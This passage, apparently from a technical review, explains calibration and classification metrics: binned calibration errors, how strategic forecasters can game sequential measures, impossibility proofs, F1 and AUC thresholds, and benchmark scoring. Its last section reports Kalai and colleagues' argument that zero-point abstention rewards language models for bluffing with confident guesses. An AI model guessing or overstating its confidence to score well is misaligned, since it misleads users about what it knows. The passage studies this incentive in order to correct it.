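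The correction doesn't make the error strictly truthful. A forecaster can rearrange the probabilities of the other classes without changing the score, as long as none overtakes the top one. The car's two predictions, with 10% for a person or 10% for an animal, would still get the same score. An evaluator who cares about that difference needs the classwise or full version.

### Ranking one forecast above another

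An evaluator usually has to compare models that are all less informative than the truth. Sometimes one model is plainly better because its forecasts Blackwell-dominate the other's, meaning they are at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever their choices and potential losses. The term is named after the statistician David Blackwell, who published a theory of such comparisons in 1951.

An equivalent condition for calibrated forecasts is that someone could produce the weaker forecast from the stronger one without knowing anything more about the outcomes. Suppose one car's model gives some images a 10% chance of showing a person and others a 10% chance of showing an animal, while a coarser model gives images in both groups a 5% chance of each. If the groups are equally large, anyone with the finer forecasts can average them to get the coarser ones, so the finer model dominates. In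 many pairs of models, neither dominates. For example, one might be better at detecting that an image shows a person or animal, and the other at telling people from animals.

Lu and colleagues proved that truthful errors preserve this order. If one calibrated predictor dominates another, its expected error is no higher, however many cases or bins the evaluator uses. In their proof, the weaker forecast adds no information once the better one is known, so outcomes occur with the probabilities that the better predictor gave. The weaker forecast is therefore a misreport of those probabilities, and under a truthful error a misreport can't have a lower expected error. For the two car models, the full version of the error is 0.180/n for the finer model and 0.185/n for the coarser one.

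Real models are at best approximately calibrated. For their truthful errors, Lu and colleagues split n times the expected error into a penalty for miscalibration and the loss the model would have after perfect recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the true frequency among the cases that received it. The better model still has the lower expected error if its advantage in recalibrated loss is at least as large as its miscalibration penalty.

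This penalty depends heavily on the test's design. If every forecast is too high by the same amount d, and the evaluator sorts n cases into m equal bins, the penalty is n × d²/m. With 5,000 cases and a bias of 1 percentage point, the penalty is 0.1 for five bins but only 0.00025 for 2,000 bins, at which point the test barely measures calibration.

### Rankings that flip with the number of bins

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) noted that calibration rankings depend on the number of bins, and recommended bins with equal numbers of cases because the rankings then changed less. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, in a family of image classifiers, the more accurate models had either lower or higher calibration errors depending on the number of bins. The same data therefore supported opposite conclusions about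 how accuracy relates to calibration.

Minderer and colleagues traced the reversal to chance. Small bins inflate the ECE, and they inflate it less for accurate models. Suppose model A is always 92% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. On 5,000 images, their approximate expected errors are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, 5 bins | 0.020 | 0.012 |
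| ECE, one image per bin | 0.164 | 0.480 |
| Corrected error × n, 5 bins | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Corrected error × n, one image per bin | 0.19 | 0.64 |

B has the better ECE with five bins, where the ECE mostly reflects A's bias of 2 percentage points, but A has the better ECE with one image per bin, where it mostly reflects chance. A has the better corrected truthful error in both cases, but only because its bias is small. If A were 93% confident, its corrected error with five bins would be 1.09/n, which is worse than B's.

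Lu and colleagues tested how stable the rankings are on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They used 50,000 images for training, 5,000 for adjusting the models' confidence and 5,000 for testing. The nine models, all already trained on a larger image collection, were three sizes of the compact network MobileNetV3-Small and six ResNets with 10 to 152 layers.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a single MobileNet 40 times on different shares of the training data, from 2.5% to 100%. In the other, they trained each of the nine networks five times, on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data. Each training run lasted 100 passes through its data, and they evaluated a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from every pass after a warm-up period. Before the test, they applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities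 more or less extreme without changing its top answers.

They then ranked the checkpoints by each error, using 5, 20 and 2,000 bins. The table shows the rank correlation between the 2,000-bin and 5-bin rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Error | One MobileNet | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ECE for confidence | −0.29 | 0.62 |
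| Squared error for confidence, uncorrected | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Squared error for confidence, corrected | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Squared error, classwise | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In the MobileNet experiment, changing the number of bins partly reversed the standard ECE's ranking of the checkpoints. With 2,000 bins, the ECE had a correlation of 0.97 with the checkpoints' error rate. With five bins, the correlation was −0.28, so the more accurate checkpoints tended to look worse calibrated. The classwise truthful error kept a correlation of at least 0.87 with the error rate in both experiments, whatever the number of bins.

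The corrected confidence error is more stable than the standard one, but it is unreliable with few bins. For the single MobileNet, its correlation with the rate of wrong answers fell from 0.998 with 2,000 bins to 0.27 with five. One likely reason is bias, because the penalty for it is 400 times larger with five bins than with 2,000. Another is chance, because a sum of only five squared totals varies a lot from one test to the next. The corrected error also agrees with accuracy partly by design, because its added term is the rate of wrong answers divided by n.

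The classwise error's stability doesn't prove that it measures calibration well either. CIFAR-100's classes are all the same size, so about 50 of the 5,000 test images belong to each. With five equal bins, the evaluator would group most of the confident predictions for a class with hundreds of predictions near zero. Overconfidence about some of these images can then cancel underconfidence about others. The experiments also cover only one data set, and nobody knows the true probabilities for its photographs, so the results can't show directly which ranking is right.

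Another way to avoid choosing bins is to sort cases by predicted probability and compare neighboring ones, as *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) does. This method estimates the squared calibration error well in experiments, but it handles only one probability per case, so it doesn't directly test full multi-class calibration.

### Use with language models

As of December 2026, no published evaluation of a language model seems to have used these truthful errors. Researchers mostly rely on the standard measures. For example, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes the ECE and two variants, one classwise and one with equal-sized bins. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score, which is truthful but doesn't measure calibration separately.

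The number of bins affects ECE here too. Language models often state their confidence in a few round numbers, so moving a bin boundary can move many answers into a different bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice test differed by about 13% between using 10 bins and using 20.

The standard calibration error (ECE) can also be lower for the less informative signal, as theory predicts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of estimating confidence on the same 842 questions. With 10 bins, the models' verbally stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 after adjustment, against 0.068 for a measure based on consensus in their behavior. But the consensus measure separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and it had a better Brier score (0.147 against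 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall share of correct answers.

An evaluator could calculate the corrected confidence error from the same data as the ECE, since both need only a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer was right. The ranking guarantee is harder to apply to language models, because they are often far from calibrated.

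## Calibration error when forecasts are made one after another

A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained on Monday before giving a probability for Tuesday. In this sequential setting, an honest forecaster reports the probability of the next event given everything that has happened so far. But the forecaster can also use past outcomes to work out how their record looks to an evaluator, and then choose later forecasts to make it look better.

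### Repairing a run of bad luck

Gokul and colleagues illustrate the exploit with three equal blocks of events. With 30 events, the first 10 are tosses of a fair coin, the next 10 do not happen and the last 10 all happen. The forecaster knows all this in advance. An honest forecaster says 50% for each of the first 10 events, 0% for each of the next 10 and 100% for each of the last 10.

Suppose 7 of the 10 coins land heads, which counts as the event happening. The honest forecaster said 50% for each coin, but the event happened 70% of the time, a gap of 0.2. These forecasts make up a third of the record, so the ECE is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coins, sees the seven heads, and then says 50% for four of the events that can't happen. The record now contains 14 forecasts of 50%, and 7 of those events happened. Every other forecast is exactly right, so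 the ECE is zero.

If tails had come up more often, the forecaster would instead have used some of the events that were certain to happen. Ten events of each kind are enough to offset any imbalance between heads and tails, so the strategic forecaster always ends with a perfect ECE. Anyone who relied on the four false forecasts prepared for something that the forecaster knew would not happen.

Averaged over all possible coin results, the two forecasters get these errors:

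| Error | Honest | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.041 | 0 |
| ATB | 0.0028 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0.083 | 0.104 |

ATB also rewards the repair, although Hartline and colleagues proved that ATB is exactly truthful when all forecasts come before any outcome. Squared error penalizes the repair because it compares each forecast only with its own outcome, so a later forecast can't cancel an earlier loss.

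### How badly the usual measures fail

For each existing measure, Haghtalab and colleagues looked for sequences of events on which honest forecasting does much worse than the best strategy. They add up errors over all T events instead of averaging them. The table shows how the total errors of honest forecasting and the best strategy grow with T on the sequences they found.

| Measure | Honest forecaster | Strategic forecaster |
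|---|---|---|
| ECE, maximum swap regret | Like T | 0 |
| Smooth error, distance to calibration, interval calibration, Laplace kernel error | Like √T | 0 |
| U-calibration | Like √T | Stays bounded |

Maximum swap regret and U-calibration measure how much people lose by acting on the forecasts. Interval calibration is a binned error plus a penalty for wide bins. Unlike these measures, squared error and the other proper scores give forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs, but they are incomplete as tests of calibration.

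The ECE does worst because it puts slightly different forecasts in separate groups. If the 10 coins had slightly different chances of heads, all between 49% and 51%, the honest forecaster's ECE would rise to about 0.17. The strategic forecaster would say 50% for all of them, repair the total as before, and still get an ECE of zero.

A forecaster can use dishonest forecasts to offset earlier errors even when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that whenever the outcomes are independent and no probability is close to 0 or 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error over T forecasts grows like √T, while some dishonest strategy keeps it down to a power of log T.

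### Scoring random halves of the record

Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is the subsampled smooth calibration error. The evaluator calculates it like this:

1. Toss a fair coin for each event, and keep the event only if the coin lands heads.
2. Calculate the total smooth error on the events that remain.
3. Average the result over all possible sets of coin tosses.

In practice, an evaluator could approximate the average with many random samples. The evaluator doesn't have to keep anything secret, because every possible sample counts toward the score.

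In the example with seven heads, the repaired record has seven events that happened and seven that did not, all forecast at 50%, so their errors cancel. A random half of the record might keep five events that happened and only two that did not, and those errors would not cancel. The repair also adds four forecasts that are each wrong by 50 percentage points, which makes the samples noisier.

| Total error over 30 events, averaged over all coin results | Honest | Repairing |
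|---|---|---|
| Smooth error | 1.23 | 0 |
| Subsampled smooth error | 0.88 | 0.69 |

Repairing the record still lowers the error, but now by 22% instead of to zero. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that for any sequence of events, even when the events depend on one another, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can reach.

The proof compares both errors with V, the sum of p(1 − p) over all events, where p is the honest forecast. If V is at least 1, the honest error is at most a constant times √V, because chance errors partly cancel. For any forecast, honest or not, the outcome differs from it by at least 0.5 with probability at least p(1 − p), so the number of large errors in the record tends to grow in proportion to V. Keeping or dropping each of these errors at random leaves a total that is typically about √V from zero, even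 if the errors cancel in the full record.

Calibration error is hard to bound when later events can depend on earlier outcomes. For example, a series of coin tosses might end as soon as heads are far ahead, which links the number of tosses to the imbalance between heads and tails. Haghtalab and colleagues divide the sequence into stretches, each with about twice the variance of the one before, and bound the error in each stretch separately.

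The theorem does not rule out gains much larger than 22%. The bound on the honest error alone contains a factor of about 260, and the proof does not optimize the constant.

### Protecting the people who use the forecasts

A small smooth calibration error doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a forecaster says 49% before each of 50 events that happen and 51% before each of 50 that don't. The average smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, yet someone who always bets on whichever outcome the forecaster rates likelier loses all 100 bets.

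U-calibration, a measure from 2023, covers this case. A user's regret is the amount by which the user did worse by following the forecasts than by following the best single, unchanging forecast. Any user's losses from acting on a forecast amount to a proper score, so U-calibration takes the largest regret over all of them:

U-calibration error = max over S of [Σ S(r, y) − min over b of Σ S(b, y)].

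Here r is the forecast, y is the outcome, b is a constant forecast, and S is any proper score between −1 and 1, where lower is better. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) asked whether a measure can give this protection and also be truthful.

Every proper score rewards honesty, but the maximum over these scores used in U-calibration may not, because the score is selected after the outcomes are known. Honest forecasts are best for any user named in advance. By chance, however, they will have served some users badly, and the maximum counts only the user served worst. Forecasters can therefore lower the maximum with dishonest reports, even though no single user would have wanted those reports.

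One way to do this is to make biased forecasts early and use later events to cancel the calibration error. Suppose 24 fair coin tosses are followed by 24 certain events. A strategic forecaster gives each toss a 62.5% chance of heads, because the certain events can later raise the share of successes but not lower it. If 12 coins land heads, the forecaster also says 62.5% for the first eight certain events. That makes 20 successes in 32 forecasts, which is exactly 62.5%, and the forecaster can then switch to 100%. Subsampling reduces the reward for this trick to a constant factor, but Qiao and Zhao found two other tricks that it doesn't weaken.

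Hedging is the simpler way to lower U-calibration error. Suppose 50 events each have a 20% chance of happening and another 50 each have an 80% chance. A forecaster who reports these chances honestly gets a positive error about two thirds of the time. For instance, if 11 of the 50 unlikely events happen, users who act only when the forecast is at least 21% would have done better to act every time. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead gets an error of zero about 99% of the time, because more than 20 of the 50 unlikely events would have to happen before any user would regret trusting the 40% forecasts.

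The hedged forecasts are worse for many users. Someone with a threshold of 30% acts on all 100 events, but with the honest forecasts they would have ignored half. U-calibration does not measure this loss because it compares users only with people who follow one unchanging forecast.

The other trick exploits sudden changes in decisions. For example, the true probability of events might start at 50%, rise after each event that happens and fall after each one that doesn't, with every step half as large as the last. If the first step is 0.4 percentage points and the outcomes are yes, no and yes, the probabilities are 50%, 50.4% and 50.2%, and the next one is 50.3%. A user with a threshold of 50.3% decided wrongly all three times, because both events with probabilities below the threshold happened and the one above it did not.

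However long this goes on, some threshold has the same property. The honest forecaster's U-calibration error therefore grows in proportion to T, while a forecaster who always says 50% keeps it to about √T. Qiao and Zhao proved that the same problem affects every complete measure that is always at least a fixed fraction of U-calibration error. Under any such measure, the honest forecaster's error on sequences like this one grows in proportion to T, while always saying 50% does about as well as it would on fair coins.

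### A step error for slightly blurred probabilities

Such sequences are artificial, since after 30 events the steps are less than a billionth of their original size. Qiao and Zhao therefore also study a setting where each true probability changes slightly at random before the forecaster sees it. This could represent a forecaster whose beliefs depend on noisy side information.

Blurring the probabilities doesn't stop hedging, so they replace U-calibration with the step calibration error:

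step error = max over thresholds a of |Σ (y − r) for all events with r ≤ a|.

The step error is essentially the measure without bins that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend, as a total instead of an average. The U-calibration error is at most eight times the step error, so a small step error protects every user. The step error also penalizes hedging, because it compares outcomes with the forecasts themselves. In the example with 100 events, the 40% forecasts are too high by about 10 events in total, while an honest forecaster's step error is typically about 4.

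The final version averages the step error over random halves of the record, as before. If the outcomes are independent, the honest forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. If the outcomes are dependent and chance spreads each probability over a range of width c, the factor is proportional to √log(1/c), and there is an additional term that grows only like a power of log(T/c). Narrowing the range from 1 percentage point to a hundredth of a point raises the factor by about 40%. Qiao and Zhao proved that this dependence on c is the best possible for their measure. As with the smooth version, the constants in the proof are too large for the result to be of much use on short records.

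### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound calibration measure can entirely remove the reward for lying, even when all the outcomes are independent. Earlier constant-factor guarantees had not settled whether this was possible.

The simplest case is a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose that 10 fair coin tosses are followed by 10 certain events. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all the coins land tails. If they do, an honest forecaster's record contains ten forecasts of 50% for heads that never came true and ten correct forecasts of 100%, so it looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 50% for the certain events, the record has twenty forecasts of 50%, half of which came true. A measure that can tell calibrated from miscalibrated records should give the second record a lower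 error. A forecaster who lies only after ten tails therefore gets a lower expected error than one who is always honest.

A measure might try to avoid this by taking the order of events into account. The general proof deals with that through a hybrid argument, which turns one kind of record into another a single entry at a time. It uses two ways of generating an entry:

- **Calibrated:** the forecast is 50% and the outcome is a fair coin toss.
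- **Miscalibrated:** half the time the forecast is 50% and the event does not happen, and half the time the forecast is 100% and the event happens.

In the miscalibrated kind, a forecast of 50% never comes true. If the measure is complete and sound, a long enough record of miscalibrated entries must have a higher expected error than an equally long record of calibrated ones. The proof connects the two through a chain of mixed records. With only three entries, the chain would look like this:

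| Record | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| B | Miscalibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| C | Miscalibrated | Miscalibrated | Calibrated |
| D | Miscalibrated | Miscalibrated | Miscalibrated |

The expected error is higher for D than for A, so it must rise somewhere along the chain. Suppose it rises from B to C. These records differ only when the second event happens, and then only in the forecast for that event, which is 50% in B and 100% in C. So for at least one version of the first entry, when the second event happens, the measure gives a lower expected error to a forecast of 50% than to one of 100%.

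The last step is to find events for which 100% would have been the honest forecast. Suppose the first entry in question is a 50% forecast for an event that did not happen. Let the first event be a fair coin toss, the second a certainty and the third another coin toss. The forecaster says 50% for the first event. If it doesn't happen, they say 50% for the second event too, and in every other case they are honest. This lie lowers the expected error when the first event doesn't happen and changes nothing when it does, so the strategy has a lower expected error overall than honesty. The same construction works wherever the rise occurs and however long the record is.

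### How small the gain can be

The argument also gives a minimum for the gain from lying. Some link in a chain of T steps must account for at least 1/T of the gap between the two kinds of record. The two records at that link differ only when the event happens, which has a chance of one half, so the gain after the right history is at least twice as large. That history requires at most T − 1 coins to land tails. Together, these give

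gain ≥ 2^(2 − T)/T × gap.

For 20 events, the factor is about 0.00000019, or roughly one five-millionth.

This number may understate the problem. Gokul and colleagues' proof works with any probability q in place of 50%, and the factor becomes (1 − q)^(T − 1)/(qT). For 20 events and q = 10%, it is about 0.07. If a measure clearly separates correct 10% forecasts from 10% forecasts of events that never happen in a record of 20, a forecaster must sometimes be able to gain a noticeable share of that difference by lying. To keep the gain tiny, the measure can penalize such small errors in short records only slightly. That isn't unreasonable, since 18 events that each have a 10% chance will all fail to happen about 15% of the time.

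As the record length T grows, the gain can shrink quickly, but not at any fixed exponential rate. For example, it can't stay below any constant multiple of 0.99^T.

Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts. According to Gokul and colleagues, those results require a measure to be truthful for every joint distribution of outcomes, including dependent ones, whereas their own main theorem requires truthfulness only when outcomes are independent. A measure that fails the weaker requirement also fails the stronger one, so Gokul and colleagues' theorem rules out more in this respect. However, Dewasurendra's versions of completeness and soundness follow Haghtalab and colleagues, whose definitions cover only some basic cases, such as a forecaster who always gives the same probability.

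Gokul and colleagues also prove that no measure meeting such basic requirements can be truthful for all joint distributions. Suppose every event has a 75% chance. Under a measure that is truthful for all joint distributions, a forecaster who always says 50% can have at most three times the expected error of one who always says 75%. If the honest forecaster's error tends to zero, the 50% forecaster's error must too, so the measure can't be sound.

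### Two steps to near-truthfulness

Gokul and colleagues then show how to get very close to exact truthfulness. They start with an ordinary calibration error, such as the average smooth error, and change it in two steps:

new error = max(old error − t, 0) + w × average squared error.

The first step subtracts a noise threshold t from the error and replaces negative results with zero. If t is large enough, an honest forecaster's error will almost never exceed it by chance, so the honest expected error is nearly zero. Since no strategy can get below zero, a forecaster can gain almost nothing by lying. In the example with 30 events, even ten heads would give the honest forecaster an average smooth error of 0.167. With a threshold of 0.17, the honest forecaster therefore always gets zero and has no error to reduce by lying.

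With the threshold alone, forecasters could misreport without penalty as long as their error stayed below it. The second step therefore adds squared error with a small weight w. This adds at least w times the noise in the outcomes to every forecaster's expected error, and every misreport adds more. With a threshold of 0.17 and a weight of 0.1, the honest forecaster in the 30-event example has an expected error of 0.0083, compared with 0.0104 for the one who repairs the record.

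Both t and w shrink toward zero as the record grows, which keeps the new error complete and sound if the old one was. For any small positive number ε, Gokul and colleagues can choose t and w so that, on long records, the honest error is at most 1 + exp(−k × T^(1 − ε)) times the best possible, where k is a positive constant. This bound also holds for dependent outcomes. The excess shrinks almost exponentially, which is nearly as fast as the impossibility theorem allows.

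The bounds for the Laplace kernel error are explicit enough to evaluate. With 10,000 events and a threshold of 0.1, lying can lower the expected error by less than a billionth after the first step. Adding squared error with a weight of 0.1 limits the honest forecaster's disadvantage to a factor of about 1.00000001.

### What the impossibility means in practice

The lack of exactness hardly matters by itself, because no forecaster would study a measure to gain a billionth of a point. The threshold is a more serious problem. With 10,000 events and a threshold of 0.1, a forecaster who is 8 percentage points too high on every forecast almost always gets zero from the calibration part. The squared error still penalizes the bias, but only weakly. If all the events are fair coin tosses, the bias raises the expected error from 0.025 to 0.0256.

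Gokul and colleagues can apply the same construction to the lower distance to calibration, but the threshold for which they prove their guarantee is then six times as large. On 10,000 events, it would be 0.6 instead of 0.1, so almost no miscalibration would be penalized.

Some designers can avoid the problem by collecting every forecast before revealing any outcome. A hospital that tests a model on past patients can do this easily and then use an exactly truthful calibration error such as ATB. A weather service can't, because its forecast for Friday would be less accurate if made before Monday's weather was known.

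Designers who score forecasts sequentially can still reward forecasters by squared error, which is exactly truthful in that setting, and use a calibration error only to diagnose problems. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) also recommend the Brier score for identifying expertise, because a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small. Subsampling doesn't solve this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can keep the subsampled smooth error to about √T, even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier forecasts. An expert who honestly forecasts fair coin tosses gets an error of the same order.

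Foster and Hart also give a simple procedure that improves the calibration of anyone's forecasts as outcomes come in, without losing their expertise. A buyer can therefore correct a knowledgeable forecaster's poor calibration, but can't add knowledge to forecasts that are merely well calibrated.

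## Classification scores: thresholds, guessing and abstention

Many evaluations count how many of a model's final answers, such as "malignant" or "benign", are right, and don't score its probabilities. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At the two conferences that don't specialize in health, more than half of the evaluations of yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, the share of correct answers. Squared error and log loss were each used in fewer than 15%.

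A yes-or-no answer shows only whether the model's probability is above or below some threshold. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold, and the best choice depends on which score is used.

### Accuracy

If a tumor has probability p of being malignant, the answer "malignant" is right with probability p and "benign" with probability 1 − p. A developer therefore maximizes accuracy by naming the more likely class, which means using a threshold of 50%. With more than two classes, the best answer is still the most likely class, even if its probability is only 20%.

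This threshold suits few real decisions. Flores and colleagues point out that accuracy in criminal sentencing counts a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. In screening for a disease that affects 2% of people, a test that gives everyone a negative result is 98% accurate.

A hospital may try to fix this by setting its own threshold, such as the 10% that doctors often use with ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model. If it still grades the resulting labels by accuracy, the developer gains by misreporting. For example, an honest estimate of 30% puts a patient in the high-risk group, and that label is right 30% of the time. Reporting 9% instead moves the patient to the low-risk group and raises the chance of a correct label to 70%.

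Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the problem with data on 894 women. The ADNEX model had underestimated their risks, and 23% more tumors were malignant than it predicted. Correcting the estimates improved every strictly truthful measure but clearly worsened nearly all the summary scores for classification at the 10% threshold. The corrected model put more women above 10%, and accuracy counts each extra false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer.

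### F1

When the event is rare, researchers often replace accuracy with F1. This score combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual events that the model catches. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of events the model catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of events it misses. Correct "no" answers don't appear in the formula.

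Suppose a classifier says yes to everything and the event occurs in a fraction b of cases. It catches every event, so TP is b, FP is 1 − b and FN is zero, all as fractions of the total. Its score is

F1 = 2b / (2b + 1 − b) = 2b / (1 + b).

A classifier that labels every case positive has an F1 score of 0.67 when the base rate is 50%, 0.18 when it is 10%, and 0.02 when it is 1%. A classifier that labels a random fraction k of the cases positive scores about 2bk/(b + k), where b is the base rate, and this score rises with k. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a developer with no information about individual cases does best by labeling all of them positive, however rare the event.

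They also found that when a developer does have information, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, provided the model is calibrated and the test is large. F1 is twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by the number of actual events plus the number of "yes" answers. Changing an answer from no to yes for a case with probability p adds 1 to the denominator and 2p to the expected numerator, which raises the ratio only if p is greater than half the current F1.

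The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 50%. It falls as the model gets worse, so a weak model should predict yes more often than a strong one. The best answer for one patient also depends on the other patients in the test. Lipton and colleagues describe a case with a 10% probability of being positive. The best answer is yes if that is the case most likely to be positive in the test, but no if the test has many other cases at 50%, because the best F1 is then about 0.67 and the threshold is about 33%.

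The problem can be harder to see when an evaluator averages F1 over many labels. Lipton and colleagues considered a system that tags biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms. If the system lacks the information to recognize a rare term, its best strategy is to attach that term very often.

The clinical study *Can smoking history, peripheral inflammation, and nutritional status discriminate Parkinson's disease?* shows how the score can mislead researchers who are not trying to game it. It tested several thresholds for a risk model on data in which 52.1% of the people had the disease.

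| Threshold | Healthy people correctly cleared | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (everyone positive) | 0% | 52.1% | 0.685 |
| 30% | 33.0% | 65.2% | 0.740 |
| 60% | 87.7% | 69.8% | 0.648 |

The study described the 30% threshold as optimal because it had the highest F1, though that threshold would wrongly flag two thirds of healthy people. The 60% threshold has a lower F1 than diagnosing everybody.

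*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, describes F1 as particularly important when one class is much rarer than the other. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* cites prenatal screening for trisomy, a rare chromosomal condition, where the standard test had high accuracy and a high AUC but caught too few of the affected pregnancies. That is a good reason to distrust accuracy for rare events, but switching to F1 only replaces a fixed threshold with a moving one, and nobody chose either of them.

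### AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, depends only on the order of the estimates. A developer paid for AUC therefore gains nothing by misreporting them, but AUC does not penalize a distortion that preserves their order, even if something else makes that distortion profitable.

For example, a company that sells the more extensive operation could replace every risk estimate with its square root without changing the AUC. A 5% risk would become 22%, and every woman with a true risk of at least 1% would reach the hospital's 10% threshold.

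Ignoring the probabilities makes sense when a fixed number of places is available. A hospital with 20 intensive-care beds can give them to the 20 patients at highest risk, whatever the exact risks are. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC when the number of places is uncertain, and the share of correct choices among the top K when the number is known to be K. AUC is harder to interpret when cases don't compete for places. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for calibrated models, it averages the loss from errors over thresholds drawn from the model's own scores. In effect, the weight given to a missed cancer depends on the model being tested, so two models may be judged by different standards.

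### Stating the costs

The designer can avoid a hidden threshold by stating what each error costs. Let a false alarm cost c and a missed event 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. For a patient with risk p, saying yes has an expected cost of c(1 − p) and saying no has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. Saying yes is cheaper when

c(1 − p) < (1 − c)p, which simplifies to p > c.

The best threshold is therefore the stated cost c, regardless of the other patients' risks. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that particular choices of costs turn this score into ordinary error or balanced error, which gives both classes equal weight. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends cost-weighted error for every system that outputs a final decision.

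A 10% threshold means that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The following results use the counts that Van Calster and colleagues report for ADNEX. The last column counts each unnecessary operation as 1 and each missed cancer as 9.

| Policy | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations | Accuracy | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX at 10% | 20 | 164 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 344 |
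| Operate extensively on everyone | 0 | 460 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 460 |
| Operate extensively on no one | 434 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 3,906 |

Operating extensively on no one scores slightly higher on accuracy than operating extensively on everyone, although it leads to more than eight times as much harm. Medical researchers often present the same comparison as net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives multiplied by a weight, here one ninth.

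The evaluator also has to fix the threshold before seeing the results. Some versions of the method search for the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data. For ADNEX, this search gives a cost of 0.35 per patient at a threshold of 6%, while doctors who use the model at 10% would incur 0.38. The search compensates for poor calibration that would still affect the doctors. It would also undo the company's square roots, so the evaluator would not notice them.

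Even with a fixed threshold, the score is truthful but not strictly truthful, because any estimate on the correct side of the threshold scores as well as the true risk. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, reports of 11% and 99% score equally well.

### Scoring decisions or probabilities

If doctors disagree about how bad each type of error is, a score at one threshold serves only some of them. Flores and colleagues argue that evaluators should then use proper scores, because these average over many thresholds. If a model gives an event probability r and the event happens, everyone with a threshold c above r has failed to act, which gives a cost-weighted error of 1 − c. Adding up these errors for all thresholds from r to 1 gives (1 − r)²/2, which is half the squared error. The same calculation works when the event doesn't happen. Squared error is therefore twice the average cost-weighted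 error over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Log loss averages over the same thresholds but gives more weight to those near 0 and 1.

Melissa Assel and colleagues had objected in 2017 that this average includes thresholds no doctor would consider. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries agreed on a threshold range of 5% to 40%. Excluding thresholds outside the relevant range can change which model scores better. Suppose four equal groups of patients have risks of 2%, 30%, 50% and 90%. One model predicts the true risks for the 50% and 90% groups but predicts 16% for the other two. Another predicts the true risks for the 2% and 30% groups but predicts 70% for the other two.

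The first model has the lower squared error, by about 0.01. But the second model's mistake harms no doctor whose threshold is in the agreed range, since 50%, 70% and 90% are all above 40%. The first model misleads every doctor with a threshold between 5% and 30%. Some would operate extensively on patients with a 2% risk, and others would fail to do so on patients with a 30% risk.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the range of thresholds that experts consider plausible. If that range is 5% to 40%, the evaluator raises any lower forecast to 5%, reduces any higher one to 40%, and calculates the squared error, up to a constant scale and a correction that depends only on the outcome. This score is truthful, though it doesn't distinguish a forecast of 50% from one of 90%. The designer has to choose the range before the developer submits, since a developer who could influence it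 would exclude the thresholds at which the model does badly.

Both sides of this debate reject scores with hidden thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues tested 32 measures for truthfulness and for a clear separation between statistical accuracy and the consequences of errors, and only F1 failed both tests. They recommend reporting net benefit over a range of thresholds alongside AUC and a calibration plot.

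### Why guessing pays on a test of knowledge

A language model can also answer a question with "I don't know". Most benchmarks give this answer zero points, the same as a wrong one. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmark scoring is one reason language models keep producing hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. In their example, two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on almost every benchmark, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores best will select for bluffing, even without intending to. Giving models access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because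 guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and they state the scoring rule:

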